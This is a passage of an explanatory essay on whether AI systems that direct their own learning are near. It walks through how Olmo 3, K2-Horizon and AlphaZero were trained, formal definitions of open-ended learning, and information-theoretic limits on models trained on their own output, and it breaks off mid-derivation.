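# Is an AI that directs its own learning near? The argument that it is a distant prospect

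## How AI systems are trained and who decides what they learn

Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a system (its parameters, often many billions of them) until the system's output scores well on some measure. A system that directed its own learning would also decide what to learn next and how to judge its progress. Researchers disagree about whether such a system is near.

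The argument that self-directed AI learning is a distant prospect rests on a description of how training works now. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) say that learning in current systems is "outsourced" to human experts, who curate the data, design the losses and rewards, and settle the order of the training stages by trial and error. Checking this description requires going through how an actual model was made and asking at each stage who chose the material, what quantity the training increased or decreased, who or what did the scoring, and why the process stopped when it did.

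Few developers publish enough to show how their models are trained and who decides what they learn. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, took about 56 days to make on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) gives a similar account of a newer and larger model, with 375 billion parameters.

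### Collecting text and predicting it

A language model starts as a network with arbitrary parameters, which is then trained on a very large amount of text. Olmo 3's text came from web crawls, academic PDFs, public code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia, and after cleaning it held over 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team removed duplicates and then ran two small classifiers over the web pages, one to sort them into 24 topics and one to score their quality. They trained the quality classifier on examples they picked, with chat and question-answering collections as good text and a sample of ordinary web text as bad.

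The team used predicted test scores to set how much of each topic to include. It trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, measured them all on a suite of test tasks, fitted a regression that predicts the scores from the mix, and computed the mix with the best prediction. The result gave science and software far more than their natural share of the web. People no longer set the mix directly, but they still influenced it by choosing the tests. When the researchers swapped in a test suite that stressed mathematics, coding or question answering, the same procedure returned a mix that favoured that skill. The K2 Team also chose its mix by predicted test scores, and about 10 trillion tokens of its data were synthetic, so people no longer write all of the training material.

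Pre-training comes next, and takes most of the computing power. Its objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, is the accuracy with which the model predicts each next token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives this as a sum to maximise; with the sign reversed it becomes a loss to minimise:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1};\, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and x₀ to x_T for the tokens of a passage. To calculate the loss, the training program takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token at each position, adds up these logarithms and reverses the sign. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 1 per cent adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction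 that lowers the loss.

The next word of the document is the correct answer, so no one has to mark the model's predictions. The evaluator, which is whatever turns an attempt into a score, needs only the text and a logarithm. The loss does not measure truth or usefulness, so the choice of text matters a great deal. A model that correctly predicts the next word of a false sentence scores as well as one that does so for a true sentence.

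Staff set the token count at which both training runs ended. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues planned a single pass through 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 updates of about 34 million tokens each, and the team changed the data mix after the first 210,000. Both teams then continued training with the same objective on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and worked reasoning, and another 100 billion to help it handle long documents.

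### Examples, preferences and rewards

A pre-trained model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions. Fine-tuning closes part of this gap by applying next-token prediction to examples of requests with good responses. Olmo 3 Think used about 2.25 million of them. The requests came mostly from public collections, and other language models generated most of the responses. The team filtered the examples, for instance by discarding code that failed its tests, and limited training to two passes through the set to avoid overfitting. They then compared several versions of the model on their test suite, tried informal questions (“vibe tests”) on the best ones, and averaged two of the versions into one.

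The researchers next trained Olmo 3 on 200,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same request, to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. They took the "better" response from a 32-billion-parameter model and the "worse" from a model of the same family about a fiftieth of the size, and presumed this ranking rather than having people judge the pairs. Further fine-tuning on the large model's responses alone had made Olmo 3 worse, but the same responses helped when paired with poorer ones.

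In reinforcement learning the model produces its own attempts, and a score, the reward, determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. For years the usual source of reward was a second model fitted to human preferences. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this with a programmatic check, which compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs a piece of code. A check of this sort is a verifier, an evaluator whose verdict follows from fixed rules, and it removes a component that the trained model could otherwise learn to game. The objective is then the average reward,

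$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

where q is a question from a dataset D, a its known answer, o the model's output and r the verifier's score. The version in *DéjàQ* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The reward itself can be tiny. In nanochat, a small teaching system by Andrej Karpathy that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses as its illustration, one line of code gives 1.0 if the model's final answer equals the stored one and 0.0 otherwise.

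Suppose a model attempts the same problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences (many versions rescale them first). If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups of attempts. Somebody therefore has to keep supplying problems that the model can solve sometimes, though a few recent systems generate such problems themselves.

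Olmo 3 Think went through this stage with roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Verifiers scored the answers that could be checked by a rule, and another language model scored the rest. The team trained the first release for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300, when it ran out of computing power while scores were still rising. It published the model's parameters, and most models learn nothing lasting after that point.

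On this record, the word "outsourced" is half right. Machines did much of the work that Dupoux and colleagues assign to human experts. They graded the web pages, computed the mix, wrote most of the example responses and judged some of the attempts. People still decided what the machines worked towards. They chose the test suite behind the mix, which models to imitate, the reward rules and the size of the budget.

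### From model to agent

A model on its own turns text into text. It becomes an agent when software around it acts on its output and feeds the results back to it. The software supplies instructions, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and usually a memory, which is a record of earlier steps that the model can consult without any change to its parameters.

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes such a loop for controlling a robot. The prompt contains a reference for the programming interface, operating guides and a task card with the instruction, the robot's initial state and the first camera images. The model reasons, writes some Python, receives text and images in return, and repeats the process. To train a small model to do this, the researchers drew 16 tasks at a time, had the model attempt each one eight times, and rewarded whole episodes. They used no demonstrations,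 so the model had to work out how to do each task itself. The researchers also chose the 45 task instances and defined the reward.

The K2 Team trained its largest model for agent work in much the same way, using sandboxes, a search engine and simulated users as the environment and a verifier to score the outcome. Such an agent has real freedom in choosing its next step, and may open one file and ignore another, or drop a search that leads nowhere. Its task and score still come from outside, though its freedom to choose steps can easily be mistaken for freedom to set them.

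### AlphaZero

When people say that a machine taught itself, they most often mean AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had learned from databases of games, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero extended self-play to all three games with a single method.

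At its centre is a neural network that takes a board position and returns two things: **p**, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of how the game will end. Before every move in training the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play forward from the current position. The simulations favour moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to positions it rates well, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of visits to each move yields a second set of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its actual move from these. It plays both sides this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and training adjusts the network to reduce

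$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second pulls the network's immediate move probabilities towards those that the search produced, using the same kind of logarithmic loss as next-token prediction but with the search, rather than text, providing the target. The third keeps the parameters from growing large. Play improves because looking ahead usually produces better move probabilities than the network's immediate ones. The network learns to reproduce these better probabilities without searching, the next search starts from the improved network, and the opponent gets stronger at exactly the same rate.

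Starting from random play, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in twelve and 21 million of Go in thirty-four. 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, the chess program that had won the 2016 computer championship, and it lost none of the 100 games in their match. It lost eight of 100 games to the leading shogi program and beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. It also discovered the twelve chess openings that people play most, without any human games to copy.

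Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of the games that they built into the program. They matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and gave the program the complete rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. They scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and counted chess and shogi games that ran too long as draws. The list is short and covers only knowledge of the games. People also chose the three games, the values of *z*, the loss, the number of simulations and the 700,000 training steps. They trained a separate network for each game, and nothing in the chess network's training could have led it to start learning Go.

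AlphaZero shows that a system can learn without human data, but not that it can learn without human direction. It generated its own training examples, but people decided what counted as success. If they had reversed the sign of *z*, the game result used in training, the same program, with the same chips and still no human games, would have learned to lose.

AlphaZero, however, did control its training material and how difficult that material was. No one wrote it a curriculum. The positions it trained on came from games it played against itself, and they grew harder as it improved. Games make this unusually easy because their rules provide a perfect simulator and an indisputable score. Dupoux and colleagues point out that learning by action depends on well-specified rewards, which are rare in natural settings.

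*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible role for the model in every part of the process, from acquiring and selecting data to updating parameters, refining answers and evaluating the results. Some of this already works. The paper cites a crawler, Craw4LLM, that picks web pages by their estimated value for training and gets over 95 per cent of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21 per cent of the pages. But the paper's definition of self-improvement requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, and it allows verifiers and reward models from outside, so AlphaZero would meet it.

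| Stage | What the system learns | What people choose | What could be handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | Nothing yet, though small classifiers learn to sort pages | Sources, filters, the tests that determine the mix | Which pages to fetch and keep |
| Pre-training | Regularities of the text | The next-token loss, the token budget | The data mix and when to change it |
| Fine-tuning and preferences | What a good response looks like | Requests, models to imitate, comparisons | Writing and ranking the examples |
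| Reinforcement learning | Ways to earn reward | Problems, verifier or judge, stopping point | The supply of problems, part of the scoring |
| AlphaZero's self-play | Which moves to prefer, how to judge a position | The game, its rules and scoring, the training method | Training games and their difficulty (already handed over), the choice of game |

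## Learning within a fixed scope and learning that sets its own direction

AlphaZero's chess network could go on improving at chess but could never have turned to Go. Stating exactly what it lacked takes two definitions. The scope of a learning process is everything that people fix from outside: the objective, the source of data or tasks, and the evaluator. Fixed-scope optimisation means getting better at the objective while the scope stays as people set it. One update has the form

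$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k;\; J, D, E)$$

where θ with the index k stands for the parameters after k updates, J for the objective, D for the source of data or tasks, E for the evaluator and U for the rule that adjusts the parameters. Only θ carries a step number, because nothing else changes. In Olmo 3's pre-training, D was a body of text. In AlphaZero's training, D was the procedure of playing the current network against itself, so the games changed constantly while their source stayed the same.

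A self-educating system chooses what to learn next, judges its own progress, keeps what it learns, and can revise the standard it judges by. In such a system, J, D and E would also have step numbers, and their next values would depend on what the system had learned so far. Changes that staff make do not count as self-education. For example, D changed when the K2 Team switched data mixes partway through training, but the model had no part in the decision.

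One problem with this definition is that the rule for replacing objectives could itself be fixed in the program, and the larger process containing that rule would then have a fixed scope. Applied strictly, this reasoning disqualifies people too, since no baby chose the brain it starts learning with. So the definition has to concern the standard a learner works by at a given time, such as winning at chess or passing a set of tests. The learner must be able to replace that standard because of something it has learned, without anyone having scheduled the change.

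### What makes a system open-ended

Writers on self-directed AI often call their goal "open-ended" learning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the term. *ROTATE* (2025), on training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, uses that definition unchanged, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) builds on it.

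In this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. An observer studies them in order and builds a statistical model to predict later ones. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how badly the model built from the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

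Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Stop the observer's studies at any point t and pick any later artifact T. Somewhere beyond T there must be an artifact T′ on which the expected loss is higher. Learnability means that further study always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

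Here the artifact T is fixed, and the observer studies more of the artifacts before it, up to t′ instead of t. The observer's expected loss on T must fall as a result.

Suppose an observer has studied 10 artifacts, and its loss is 2.0 on the 20th and 3.0 on the 30th. The higher loss on the 30th illustrates novelty. The observer then studies five more artifacts, and its loss on the 20th drops to 1.2, which illustrates learnability. Three numbers cannot establish either property. Novelty also requires an artifact harder than the 30th, another harder than that, and so on without end. Learnability requires the loss to fall with every further artifact studied. Hughes and colleagues admit that this is "rather strict" and suggest a looser version in which a rise in the loss need only be improbable.

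Random noise is always new in a trivial sense, but the definition excludes it. If a television shows one of eight patterns at random, each equally likely, an observer who has learned these odds has a loss of 2.08 on every future frame, using a logarithmic loss like the one in pre-training. Later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television does not meet the novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, some channels will surprise the observer more than others. But the old channels carry no information about the next one, so more study does not lower the loss, and the television does not meet the learnability requirement.

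| Sequence | After 10, loss on the 20th | After 10, loss on the 30th | After 15, loss on the 20th | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Novel and learnable |
| One kind of noise, odds already known | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 | Not novel, nothing left to learn |
| Noise of an ever-changing kind | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Novel, not learnable |

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time horizon. A series of aircraft designs would be novel to both a mouse and an aerospace engineering student, but only the student could learn from them. An oracle who knew the perfect strategy for Go would never find a version of AlphaZero novel. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it is open-ended for a limited period. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from a pool of 25 billion simulated task variants and began to run out of novelty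 after about a month of training.

They class AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers. The artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy. Expert players fail to predict its moves, play better against it after studying them, and then lose to newer versions. POET, a system that breeds simulated environments together with agents to solve them, also qualifies. Random mutations make the environments unpredictable, but each mutation is small, so an environment's ancestry is a good guide to its present form. POET also moves agents between environments, and some learn to solve environments that direct training could not. POET will level off once its agents can handle every terrain the program can generate.

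The paper concludes that foundation models, which are large general-purpose models trained on broad data, do not qualify. Developers typically train them on a fixed dataset. If the model could learn the patterns in that dataset, a capable enough observer could learn them too, after which nothing the model produced would be novel to that observer. A human reader, who cannot remember the whole dataset, may still find the output endlessly surprising. The paper also acknowledges that developers retrain models on new data and that new material in the prompt might allow endless recombination. Its conclusion dates from 2024 and applies best to pre-training. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, the model learned from its own attempts at a fixed list of problems, rather than from a fixed dataset of answers.

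### Endless output under an unchanging aim

AlphaGo's objective throughout training was to win at Go. If AlphaGo counts as open-ended, then a system can be open-ended without ever changing its aim.

A mathematical example shows this more clearly because the learning in it never ends. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) study bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action, receives a noisy reward and tries to learn which actions bring good rewards. Their "insatiable" bandit amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At each turn, the agent chooses a finite number of switches to turn on, and its reward is the sum of their values plus noise.

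About 16 per cent of the switches have a positive value. An agent that turned switches on blindly would lose 1 per switch on average. An agent that first learned each value exactly, and turned on only the positive ones, would gain about 0.08 per switch examined. Because there are always more switches to examine, this agent can keep raising its reward without any change to the reward rule.

Zhu and Van Roy turn this into a definition by measuring how much an agent must know to earn a given reward:

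$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} I(\theta; A)$$

In this formula θ stands for the hidden values (not for a network's parameters), A for the agent's choice of action, and I for the information that the choice carries about the hidden values. B is the least information that suffices for an expected reward of at least ρ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average of B grow in proportion to time. An ordinary bandit with eight levers is not open-ended, because naming the best lever takes at most three bits, however long the agent plays. In the insatiable bandit, an agent that considers only some fixed number of switches also hits a ceiling. The example still works when every reward is either 0 or 1, so it does not need rewards that grow without limit. But it assumes an infinite supply of independent things worth finding out.

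They built this definition because they think an agent could keep producing novel and learnable strategies without getting any better at its task. *TerraLingua* (2026), an experiment with populations of language-model agents that produce texts, provides some evidence that novelty alone is not a sufficient test. Two versions of the simulated world yielded higher rates of novel texts, but these texts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, against 0.73 in the version with the most complex texts. The novel texts were mostly noisier and did not build on one another. Hughes and colleagues never proposed novelty as a sufficient test, however, and this result does not count against combining it with learnability.

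Some writers use a stricter definition of open-endedness. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), a fixed system may follow many different paths but stays within the possibilities its rules define, and strong open-endedness requires it to alter those rules. AlphaGo does not meet this definition because it does not alter its rules.

A learner can also set its own direction without producing endless new output. One example is a pensioner who takes up watercolours, decides after a year that she paints well enough, and stops. A measure of self-direction therefore has to assess how much of the scope people have handed over to the learner, not whether its output is endless.

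### A ladder of what people hand over

The parts of the scope form a rough ladder, ordered by how much control people give up. Imagine a program that learns to translate.

| What people hand over | What the translation program would do | A system that does something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Write its own model translations of given sentences | Language models that label given questions themselves |
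| Data | Find or generate the texts it trains on | AlphaZero, with its self-played games |
| Tasks | Decide to practise legal contracts, or Finnish | POET, with its evolving terrains |
| Evaluator | Build and revise its own judge of translation quality | Agents that evolve together with their evaluators |
| Direction | Conclude that recording dying languages matters more, and switch to that | No clear example |

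Systems need not climb the ladder in order. For example, a model that grades its own answers to textbook questions has taken over part of the evaluator's job, while people still choose the tasks. The lower part of the ladder resembles a scale that Yang and colleagues use, which runs from questions with answers, through questions alone, to no starting data. They expect fully autonomous self-improvement to use neither outside data nor other models as judges. Even then, the system would be improving at whatever its builders had first set it to do.

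Learning to evaluate work is different from learning to choose its direction. The translation program could build an excellent judge of translations without ever evaluating whether it should be translating. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this kind of failure frame lock-in. A training loop can have accurate scores, varied data and stable results and still pursue an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own measurements don't reveal the problem because none of them tests the objective itself.

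Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-improvement by whether the evaluator is fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, without a fixed external standard. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by searching on seven themes, then searching further in areas that the first round had covered thinly. They sorted the papers by what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its abilities through training (340), its evaluator (318) or the research process itself (139). The other 60 concern theory, limits and safety. They also recorded whether a person reviews each change, audits the outcomes of an automatic process, or has no role. They conclude that nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement.

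The survey gives no figure for "nearly all", and it sorted papers using keyword rules and a single annotator's corrections. About one in seven of the extra papers were off the subject, and unpublished work inside the leading AI companies is missing. The definition depends on whether the evaluator is fixed, but the survey equates the bounded papers with those where a person still audits the outcomes. A system that rewrites its evaluator under human audit would therefore count as bounded, although the definition leaves that doubtful. The scheme also takes the objective as given, as its makers say openly, so it has no separate category for a paper about a system that changed its own direction. The survey is good evidence of what researchers have been working on, but much weaker evidence of what they could build.

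Several other schemes also reserve their top level for systems that set their own direction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves its highest level for a system that identifies important problems itself. Systems one level below form subsidiary questions within a domain that people define. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes building an open model for mathematics and search, uses nearly the same boundary to rate how far AI ran the project's own research and development. By consensus, the team placed no task at the top level. It put experiments and deployment one level below, seven other tasks a level below that, and the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm lower still. These are the builders' own ratings of a single project, but they show that people hand over some kinds of work to AI more fully than others.

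*The Fire We're Trying to Build*, an essay on self-evolving AI, describes three tiers of AI systems. The first tier is today's models, which are static. On the second, a person names a hard problem, and the system finds its own intermediate steps and updates its own parameters while working on it. On the third, the system decides which gaps in its knowledge are worth filling. The step from the second tier to the third matches the top of the ladder. In the step from the first to the second, the system begins both to choose its own intermediate tasks and to keep what it learns. Either change can occur without the other, so some systems fit none of the tiers.

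Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, measure something that the ladder leaves out, namely whether a system can invent the concepts it thinks with. They imagine a model that has never met mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. Would it come up with the concept of number and use it again later? They say that no current system does this. A new concept π earns its place, on their account, if it shortens the solutions to a whole family F of problems by more than it costs to describe:

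$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f)$$

L(π) is the length of the concept's description. L(f) and L′(f) are the lengths of the shortest solution to problem f that a limited search can find without the concept and with it. If a concept takes 20 units to describe and shortens ten solutions from 30 units each to 25, the total falls from 300 to 270, including the description. The concept must also let the search solve some problem it couldn't solve before. As written, these requirements conflict, because an unsolved problem counts as infinitely long. Whenever the concept makes a new problem solvable, the right-hand side is infinite and the comparison of lengths no longer tests anything. Summing only over problems that were solvable without the concept would fix this.

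Cao and Yang also point out that a concept's value may lie in problems that no one can yet state, so no existing evaluator can score it properly. On their own four-level ladder, they put systems that search for better programs against a fixed test on the second level. Systems that build a library of reusable program fragments are on the third, because they invent a kind of concept, though within a domain and by a standard that people supply. Cao and Yang place no existing system on the fourth level, where a system would revise both its concepts and its standards.

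### Evolution, a schoolchild and an agent left to explore

Hughes and colleagues count biological evolution as open-ended, but it fits the ladder badly. Nobody gave it answers, data or tasks. Its standard, leaving descendants, has not changed since life began, but what it takes to meet that standard keeps changing because every new species alters the conditions for others. No part of the process compares aims and switches between them. Evolution is therefore neither a self-educating system nor a process whose scope people fixed. It shows that endless invention does not require a self-set aim. Under the same unchanging standard, it also produced animals that revise their own aims, though this took a planet and billions of years.

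A child at school starts by learning within a fixed scope, because the school chooses the syllabus, the exercises and the marks. Suppose she then reads a book about volcanoes, stops caring about her geography mark, and judges her progress by whether she can explain an eruption to her brother. A year later she decides that explaining is not enough and wants to predict one. She has chosen what to learn, judged her progress, kept what she learned and twice changed her standard. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) says that people meet an open-ended world through curiosity and hypothesis-driven exploration. The child directs her own learning even though she did not choose to be curious and someone else wrote the book. Machines have to be judged the same way, so a system may be able to set its own direction even if engineers supplied its first curiosity signal.

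Suppose a user tells a language-model agent to "explore whatever you like". The user has nominally let the agent choose both its tasks and its direction. The agent will pick topics, and it may well say halfway through that it now cares about something else. But its parameters do not change, so it retains no learning unless its notes count as learning. It is also hard to tell whether the change of interest it reports affects what it does. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which long conversations between language models drifted towards the same kinds of end state whatever the topic, which would be surprising if freedom were enough to produce self-direction. That experiment involved only conversation, and an agent with tools and real data might behave differently.

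A better test would give a system an outdated objective and score whether it notices. Chen and colleagues propose such a test and say none exists yet. They suggest measuring, for instance, whether a system abandons a line of work while its scores are still rising, and whether later results show that it was right to do so. Until someone runs such tests, the finding of "no clear example" at the top of the ladder partly reflects that nobody has looked systematically.

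### The argument that self-educating AI is distant

With these distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A system that educates itself must be able to revise what it learns and the standard by which it judges its learning.
2. Present methods optimise a standard that people give them.
3. More of the same, in the form of larger models, more data or longer training, does not produce the ability to revise the standard.
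4. No other known method supplies that ability.
5. So self-educating AI is a distant prospect.

Different people defend different steps of the argument. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik hold a version of premise 2 when they say that current systems outsource their learning to human experts. Cao and Yang hold premises 2 and 3. They argue that existing systems differ from open-ended ones in kind, and not in model size, quantity of data, computing power at the time of use, context length or the software around the model. They also suggest research directions that might close the gap, so they are not committed to the conclusion about time.

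*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) presents premise 3 as a formal result. A system may keep improving its predictions within one language for describing the world without becoming able to construct a new language. The result assumes unbounded novelty, which the paper acknowledges no finite system can produce on its own. That limit would apply to a single human brain as much as to a computer. Chen and colleagues report a narrower claim by Zenil, that self-training degenerates if the share of signal from outside shrinks towards zero. This claim supports premise 3 only for systems cut off from the world.

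*The Fire We're Trying to Build* comes closest to premise 4. It says that learning continuously without losing old knowledge will probably require new optimisation methods, networks that can grow, and new ways to define a loss for open-ended goals, and that none of these is an incremental improvement on existing techniques.

Hughes and colleagues accept much of premise 3 and reject premise 4. They expect that scaling up models on passively collected data will soon stop improving them and will not lead to superhuman intelligence. Yet they think "there may be only a few remaining steps" to open-ended foundation models, through reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary search. But by their definition of open-endedness, AlphaGo was already open-ended for human observers in 2016, even though it did not choose its own aim.

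## Mathematical arguments that learning from data has a ceiling

Premise 3 states that larger models, more data and longer training do not give a system the ability to revise its own standard. Experience alone could never settle this, because an opponent can always ask for a larger model, so some researchers have looked for a proof. The most detailed attempt is *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), which examines whether a language model could keep improving by training on its own text. The current version corrects two earlier claims that were too strong. One correction makes the ceiling less strict, and the other confirms that it also applies to the methods the three researchers favour.

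### A model trained on its own output

Suppose a language model, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" 70 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 30 per cent. Its developers collect a vast number of these answers and train a successor to predict them, using the same logarithmic loss as in pre-training. If Q is the distribution of the old model's answers and R that of the successor's, the average loss is

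$$-\sum_{x} Q(x)\log R(x) \;=\; H(Q) + \sum_{x} Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}$$

where x runs over the possible answers. H(Q), the entropy, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the old model's answers vary. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from any difference between R and Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when R equals Q. The successor with the lowest loss is therefore an exact copy. A successor that answers 70/30 has an average loss of 0.611. One that answers 80/20 is nearer the truth but has a loss of 0.639, so training would push it back towards its predecessor's mistakes.

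Developers can collect only a finite number of answers, so the copy is never quite exact. Zenil and colleagues work out what happens when each generation trains on only N answers from the one before. They measure diversity by V, the probability that two answers picked at random will differ, and show that on average

$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

In the example, V starts at 0.42. With 10 answers per generation, it falls on average to about 0.15 after ten generations, while with 1,000 answers it hardly changes. If N stays fixed, one of the two answers eventually disappears. But the sampling errors are not biased towards either answer, so the expected share of each stays where it began. The series of models therefore has a 70 per cent chance of ending with only "Canberra" and a 30 per cent chance of ending with only "Sydney". The last model is completely certain but no more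 likely to be right than the first. This is why Zenil and colleagues do not count change as improvement unless a criterion from outside the model gives it a direction.

The developers could instead train the successor on the old model's most common answer to each question. That would correct the answer about Australia, but wherever the wrong answer is the more common one, the successor would give it every time. If the most common answers are usually right, the average score would rise, but only once, because the successor would always give the same answer to a given question and repeating the step would change nothing. Zenil and colleagues treat any such rule as an addition to the learning system, so their result about copying covers pure imitation but not everything that people call self-training.

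### More computing power with the same target

The same equation describes ordinary pre-training if a body of text replaces the old model's answers. Developers hardly ever use text in its natural proportions. Zenil and colleagues write the chosen mix as

$$P_w(x) = \frac{w(x)\,P(x)}{Z_w}$$

where P is the natural distribution, w(x) is the weight that filtering, repetition or deliberate selection gives to each text x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces this mix exactly, and nothing in the loss determines w. With more computing power the model gets closer to the mix. A larger network may get closer still, because it can represent more distributions. The target itself does not move. For Olmo 3 it came from the quality classifier, the regression over tiny models, and the tests that the team had picked.

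This is the most secure version of premise 3. It is nearly true by definition, because as long as people keep the target fixed, more training only brings the model closer to it. But it doesn't establish that a trained model cannot revise a standard. Human writing includes laboratory notebooks in which scientists give up on a question, and letters in which people explain why they no longer want something. A model that predicts such passages well may have to represent how people change their aims. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network can learn algorithms of its own while it minimises the loss, and claim only that the loss does not guarantee this. They add that if a system learns to choose its own data, that choice becomes part of the system, so w is no longer fixed from outside.

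### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Information theory supplies a more general ceiling, the data-processing inequality. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D a set of observations, B background knowledge, and Y anything that a procedure computes from D and B, with the help of random numbers if it likes. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However long a computation runs, its result cannot contain more information about M than the observations and background knowledge already did. If a photograph shows a sealed envelope, for example, no image processing will reveal the letter inside.

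People are subject to the same limit, and scientists get past it by opening the envelope. There is also a great deal of room below the ceiling. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with an object hidden in one of n places. A learner that can inspect only b of them obtains, on average,

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits of information about where it is. With eight drawers and a coin in one of them, opening no drawers yields 0 bits and opening four yields 2. Opening seven yields all 3 bits, since a coin that has not turned up by then must be in the eighth. The contents of the drawers fixed the answer from the start, but the learner still had to look.

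Much useful learning consists of working out what is implied by information the learner already has. The rules of chess determine perfect play, and AlphaZero improved by deriving more of their consequences. Similarly, a large number contains all the information about its factors, but finding them may still take years. Zenil and colleagues favour methods that search for short programs that could have produced the data, and in one of the paper's corrections they now say that such methods do not escape the inequality. A better search extracts more of the information already in the data.

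They tested this with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of zeros and ones. Each method was given the first 16 digits of a string and had to predict the next 64. A small neural network, trained by next-token prediction on those 16 digits, got 54 per cent right, little better than tossing a coin. A program that searched a list of possible rules, kept those that matched the 16 digits and averaged their predictions got 75 per cent right. Its accuracy rose when the researchers included longer rules in the search, although it was given no new data. The comparison is rather unfair to the network, since the list always contained the true rule. But it does show that a method can keep drawing new predictions from a fixed set of observations, and that some methods can draw more than others.

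### How much outside data is enough

If a model that copies itself goes nowhere, the next question is how much contact with the outside world it needs. Zenil and colleagues answer this for a simple case. P is a fixed distribution that the model ought to match, such as real text, and the model begins at some other distribution Q with the index 0. In round s the developers mix a share α of outside data with a share 1 − α of the model's own output, and the new model matches the mixture exactly:

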